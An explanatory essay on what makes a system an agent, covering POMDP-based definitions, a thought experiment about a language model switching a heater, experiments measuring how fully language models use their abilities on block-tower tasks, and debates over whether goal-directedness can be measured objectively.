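A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard mathematical description of a problem in which a decision-maker can't directly observe the state of the world. It receives clues about the state and earns rewards that depend on the state and on its actions. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with a consistent interpretation of it as solving a POMDP.

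Imagine a mechanical mouse that contains a dial reading between 0 and 1. Someone proposes to interpret the dial as the mouse's belief that the cheese is on the right, and getting the cheese as its goal. The dial starts at 0.9. The mouse also has a smell detector, which signals "left" 80 per cent of the time when the cheese is on the left and 20 per cent of the time when it is on the right. After one such signal, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a new belief of

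(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69.

The dial must therefore move to about 0.69, and the mouse should still go right on ice with p = 0.75. After a second signal the dial must fall to 0.36, and the mouse should go left. If the dial moves to any other reading, or the mouse goes right at 0.36, this interpretation is wrong, though another one might fit.

The beliefs have to be consistent, but they don't have to be true. The smell detector might be broken, and there might be no cheese. Whether an interpretation fits depends only on the machine, not its surroundings. So if a thermostat has a consistent interpretation as an agent, that interpretation still fits when someone replaces the heater with a cooler, though the thermostat then has false beliefs about what its switch does.

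Biehl and Virgo note that, unlike Kenton and colleagues, they don't consider the process that created the system. On their account, a frozen program that always goes right could count as an agent that believes the cheese is usually on the right and never learns anything new, whether it came from training on thousands of runs or from a typing error. Kenton and colleagues would say that the training process was an agent but the typing error involved none.

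This avoids questions about what evolution decided, but it makes it easy for something to count as an agent. Even a stone qualifies if it can have an empty goal, under which every outcome is equally good. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), on which Biehl and Virgo build, says that a system can have several interpretations and that how it works can't determine which is correct. According to *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), the observer chooses the interpretation. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a theorist who studies a robot of unknown purpose and wants to find every goal it could consistently be pursuing.

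In other ways the account is very strict. An interpretation fits only if the machine updates its beliefs exactly as Bayes' theorem requires, so a real mouse that learned roughly where the cheese was would not qualify. The observer must also know everything about the machine's inner workings, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption. They offer their definition as one example of a possible precise account, and expect that different assumptions would lead to other notions of agency.

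An experimenter could learn how the mechanical mouse's dial works by setting off the smell detector and recording what happens. That interferes with the mouse's inputs, whereas changing the ice interferes with the results of its actions. The dial tracks only where the cheese is, so when p falls to 0.25, the mouse will keep choosing as if the ice were the same. It will miss most of the cheese, even though its beliefs will stay consistent.

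## Language models whose task is changed

A language model is a program that takes in a text and calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Other software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The calculation uses billions of numbers called weights, which developers adjust during training and usually leave unchanged afterwards. The text the model works from, called its context, contains the user's request, or prompt, and the conversation so far.

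Any language model passes the weakest version of the test, because almost any change to the prompt changes the reply. But the reply may also change without any interference, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. To tell whether a change to the prompt made the difference, an experimenter has to compare many replies from before the change with many from after it.

To see what it would take to pass the stronger versions, suppose someone connects a model to the switch in the thermostat's room and prompts it to keep the room at about 20°C. Every ten minutes the software adds the latest temperature to the context, and the model outputs "on" or "off". If someone opens a window, a competent model will output "on" more often, compensating for the lost heat as a thermostat does.

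Someone then replaces the heater with a cooler without mentioning it. The context soon contains a record of the model answering "on" while the temperature falls from 19°C to 18°C to 17°C. A model that could use this record would start answering "off" when the room was cold, even though its weights hadn't changed.

### Fixed weights and a changing context

Two people could agree about everything this model does and still disagree about whether it has adapted. Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained policy that no longer changes is generally not an agent. Whether this applies to the model depends on what counts as its policy.

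One could say that the weights determine the policy. A policy, written π(a | x), is the probability of action a given input x. If x is the whole context, the weights determine π for every possible context, including those that mention a cooler. On this view, the policy stays the same and the model answers "off" because its input is different, much as a thermostat opens its switch because the room is warmer.

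One could also split the input into the latest reading and the record of earlier readings. For each record, a rule links the latest reading to an answer, and in the imagined case this rule reverses.

| Latest reading | Answer after a record of heating | Answer after a record of cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 18°C | on | off |
| 22°C | off | on |

On this description the model has changed its policy because its answers now have different effects, which is adaptation to consequences.

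If the whole history counts as input, then nobody adapts to anything. A woman who learns that someone has swapped the wires behind two light switches could also be described as following one fixed rule whose input is everything that has ever happened to her. Her learning changes her brain, while a conversation leaves the model's weights alone, but the context is also a stored state of the system. The real difference is how long the change lasts. When the conversation ends, the model goes back to answering "on" in a cold room. Some people with severe amnesia can also adjust to a new situation for a few minutes and then lose what they learned, and few would deny that they had adjusted.

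There is a good case that such a model adapts within a context, though the adaptation ends with that context. Training gave the model its ability to use a record, but it learned from the record that this switch cools this room.

An experimenter would still have to rule out simpler explanations. If the prompt announces that the heater is now a cooler, the model may answer correctly because its training text contained advice about heating. Made-up commands with unannounced effects would be a better test. The experimenter could also disconnect the switch and cool the room by other means. If the model still reverses its answers, it is responding to a pattern of temperatures rather than the effects of its answers. Passing these tests may still not show that the model is an agent. *Interrogating artificial agency* uses ChatGPT as an example to argue that judging whether a system is an agent requires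 looking at its architecture as well as its behaviour.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* counts changes within a context as adaptation. It says that language models adapt to the conversation without changing their internal parameters, and that thermostats do not adapt at all. But its own definition of adaptation requires a system to change its behaviour when the relation between actions and outcomes changes, in a way that maintains its performance. A chatbot that switches to French when the user does is using its context, but it is not adapting in this sense.

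Part of the policy may also be outside both the weights and the context. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes language-model agents as a learned core joined to an engineered runtime, the program that turns the model's text into actions. In the imagined room, this program controls how many past readings stay in the context. If it kept only the latest one, the same weights would drive the room towards −25°C, because nothing in the context would show that "on" made the room colder.

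### How fully models use their abilities

Some researchers have tried to measure how strongly a language model pursues a goal. In 2024 MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt proposed scoring a system by how accurately one can predict its choices if one assumes it pursues a given goal as well as possible. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) illustrates this with a mouse in a grid, which scores highest if it always makes the one best move towards the cheese and lowest if it moves at random.

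A mouse that wanted the cheese but couldn't smell it would score badly too. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures based on performance probably reveal more about ability than about goal-directedness. They ask instead how far a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

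A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that fully uses its abilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

They tested this with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10 per cent. With one reading each, a 9-centimetre block will seem taller than a 10-centimetre one about 23 per cent of the time. Averaging nine readings of each block reduces this to about 1 per cent.

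To measure a model's capability, Everitt and colleagues asked it only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high. Choosing two at random gives an average tower of 16 centimetres. If the simulated builder averages 17.8 and the model's own towers average 17.2, the model's score is its gain over random choice divided by the builder's gain, which is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67.

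The experimenters ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

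Another task included interference that tests for compensation. The models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and build them. Each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and each status update had a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. No model did the full task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did nearly as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, yet did no better than the others at the full task. The score combines planning, building and recovery, so it doesn't isolate how well a model corrects a random action. Comparing results with and without the random actions would do that.

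The experimenters also had models build a tower of 15 blocks that fell once it reached a certain height. A model could then rebuild or give up. Except for the Gemini models, those that rebuilt more tended to score higher on the main tasks. Rebuilding is a measure of persistence, but it has the same weakness as the wasp's forty trips into her burrow, because a builder that adapts to consequences might reasonably stop if the tower keeps falling at the same height. Everitt and colleagues recognise a similar problem with counting the measurements a language model takes, since the model can get stuck repeating its own output.

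Gemini 2.0 Flash was given a prompt saying either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Its performance rose with encouragement and fell with discouragement, especially with five blocks, but even with encouragement it performed far below its abilities. The discouraging prompt is a little like devaluing a rat's food, since it makes the result worth less. But it also in effect tells the model to try less hard, an instruction the rat never gets. A closer equivalent would be to tell the model, after it had measured the blocks, that the shortest tower now wins.

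The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and doesn't depend much on the task. That is a reasonable reading, though the evidence is limited to eight models and one simulated world. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested.

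A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals either. Developers may have trained it to keep its output short, and a model that weighs brevity against accuracy will take few measurements. Everitt and colleagues make this point themselves and leave open whether language models are best understood as agents.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a task more like the icy mouse's. GPT-OSS-20B sees a map of a grid with walls and a goal, and chooses to move up, down, left or right. The experimenters ran it ten times on each grid. They kept its reasoning short because on large or crowded grids it would not finish reasoning even with 10,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model produces). A wrong move on such a grid could therefore come from limited ability, which is the confusion that Everitt and colleagues tried to remove.

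Redrawing the walls or moving the goal in such a grid tests for plasticity and compensation. To test for adaptation to consequences, an experimenter could secretly swap the effects of "left" and "right". A model might discover the swap if it had a record of its earlier moves, but it could not do so from the current map alone, however capable it was.

### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively

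Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from several arguments that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure". In their view, a score measures only how well a system fits the framework someone has used to describe it.

In some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a mouse's choices make no difference. If there is no cheese in the grid, every path is equally good, so nobody can distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. The same is true if the supposed goal is to reach a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and his co-authors had proved that their measure gives a score of 0 when a system can't affect the result. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed.

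This is a good argument against measuring goals by watching a system in one fixed environment. It is a much weaker argument against testing by interference, because an experimenter can put cheese in the grid. We can't tell from a score of 0 in an empty grid whether the system has a goal, just as we can't tell by watching a cat at an empty mousehole for an hour.

The problem of granularity, or how specifically to describe a goal, is harder. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. More detail can always be added, and each addition gives a slightly different goal. Experimenters can separate some of these goals, as they did with the mice that filled up on one flavour of drink and then worked for another, but no finite set of experiments excludes every alternative.

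The same is true of most scientific claims, and it doesn't usually make them subjective. Someone who has shown that a mouse will leave cheddar for brie has found out something about the mouse. The objection does show that the claim "this system is goal-directed" is incomplete until someone specifies the goal and the alternatives that the experiment ruled out. This matters especially for language models, because a prompt such as "build a high tower" doesn't specify how much effort the height is worth.

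Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. The best choice for each mouse depends on what the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. That makes exact measurement impractical in many real settings, but a quantity can be objective even when calculating it takes too much computation. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a failure to measure something might only show that the framework is inadequate.

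Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals can be found inside a system, as some researchers try to do. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained other programs to identify a network's task from its raw weights. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, because many different settings of the weights can perform the same task.

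The result supports the narrower conclusion that these programs couldn't read the task from raw weights. An experimenter could probably have told many of the networks apart by giving them examples from both tasks and seeing which they sorted correctly. A network that sorts points also probably doesn't have a goal in the relevant sense, since its answers have no effects that it could adapt to.

Their best argument, which concerns Dennett, is that if attributing a goal is only a useful way to predict a system, different attributions can each be right in their own context, and a score has nothing further to measure. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues for applying the intentional stance to language models in particular. Describing a hammer as having intentions adds nothing, but the essay holds that physical and design descriptions aren't enough to predict a language model, because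 its output is in practice indistinguishable from a person's. A program trained on human writing would probably produce text like a person's whether or not it had goals, so the resemblance is weak evidence that it has them.

Predictions about interference are stronger evidence. Suppose one observer thinks the model in the cold room has the goal of keeping the room at 20°C, and another thinks it has the goal of answering "on" to low readings. They predict the same answers until someone connects the cooler. Their predictions then differ, so at least one of them is wrong. What happens to the room doesn't depend on either observer's framework, although the score may.

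Despite their title, Rajcic and Søgaard don't consider existing measures fundamentally misguided. They accept them as tools if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. They recommend watching many systems interact in realistic simulations, looking for features such as persistence without first defining goals. But an observer can't say that a system persists without specifying what result it seeks, so simulation still requires a goal to be specified. Rajcic and Søgaard also admit that a simulation may go out of date as people find new uses for language models. Like Rajcic and Søgaard, Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* rejects the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual.

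### Thermostats, chatbots and software agents

The psychologist Michael Tomasello has a simpler criterion. On the podcast Mindscape, he said that a machine that acts intelligently without a person controlling it must have a goal state, a way to perceive whether its surroundings match that state, and a way to act when they don't. A thermostat meets this criterion even though a person sets its goal, but a fan doesn't, because a person decides when the room is too warm. He also agreed with his 11-year-old daughter that a traffic light on a timer is a dumb machine, and she suggested improving it with a camera to detect where the cars were.

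How well a language model meets this criterion depends on how it is set up. A model that writes one reply and stops never observes the reply's effects, so it can't correct anything. A thermostat is closer than such a model to being an agent by Tomasello's standard. A model that controls a switch and then receives the temperature reading has the same basic structure as the thermostat.

In *Agency and Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) describes several types of psychological agent that differ in how they regulate themselves. In the interview, he says that mammals can consider different possibilities before they act. He also guesses that organisms without a nervous system have no goals. It seems odd to give a goal to a thermostat and deny one to a bacterium. He could reply that *E. coli* compares the present concentration with the recent past rather than with a goal state, but he doesn't make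 this argument.

Computer scientists have never agreed on what an agent is. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the word in artificial intelligence to a 1973 paper about a program component that "plays a role on cue according to a script", which is almost the opposite of what people now mean by it. In 1995 Wooldridge and Jennings warned that "agent" could become a "noise term". Companies' recent definitions often require a particular technology. Anthropic, for example, defines agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which would exclude animals.

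Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. It must have lasting, measurable effects on its environment. It must pursue goals through multi-step planning, and the goals must adapt to the environment. It must also keep a representation of the environment that persists between interactions. Basic chatbots don't meet these requirements, and neither does a model that handles each input separately. A thermostat doesn't qualify either because, although it affects the room, it doesn't plan.

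The requirement that something persist between interactions matters for the model with the cooler. If the software wipes the context every evening, the model has to learn again each morning that "on" makes the room colder. If the model can save a note about this and read it the next day, it may start with the right answer. Deleting the note would show whether the improvement depended on it. This difference is important to someone deciding whether to leave a model in charge of a building. Persistence is less convincing as a condition on agency, because it would exclude a person with severe amnesia who was cooking dinner.

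The requirement of lasting effects is also hard to apply to conversation. A chatbot's advice may lead someone to sell a house, and few movements of a robot arm have larger effects. But the chatbot usually receives no later information about the sale, so it can't adapt to the consequences of its advice.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) ask whether language models are agents, and examine both how the models work and the extensions people use to make them more agent-like. The three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 are much harder for a language model to meet than Bent's. A saved note may help a model regulate a room, but the model doesn't produce or maintain the computer it runs on, and it loses nothing if the room freezes. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* acknowledges that its definition covers only choosing the means to a given goal, and that generating one's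 own goals is a stronger condition.

### Consciousness and moral status

A model could adapt to every change in its task and still have no experiences. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* says that its definition concerns how a system functions, not whether being that system feels like anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, also treats consciousness as a separate question, and warns against attributing either too many or too few mental states to language models. It describes a model's reports about itself as weak evidence, so an experimenter can't settle whether a model has experiences by asking it.

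Hofstadter treated consciousness as the extreme opposite of the wasp's "sphexishness". If he were right, a system that escaped from every repetitive routine would be a strong candidate for consciousness. But this inference depends on his account of what consciousness is, which the behaviour alone doesn't support.

Bent says a being has "agency" if it can act on purpose and in ways that carry meaning in a society or a moral order. To avoid implying that software has this capacity, Bent uses "agenticness" for the degree to which a system has agent-like features. Bent's definition of agency connects it with taking part in moral life, which is different from being owed moral concern. A newborn baby, for example, can't be responsible for anything, but other people still have duties to it.
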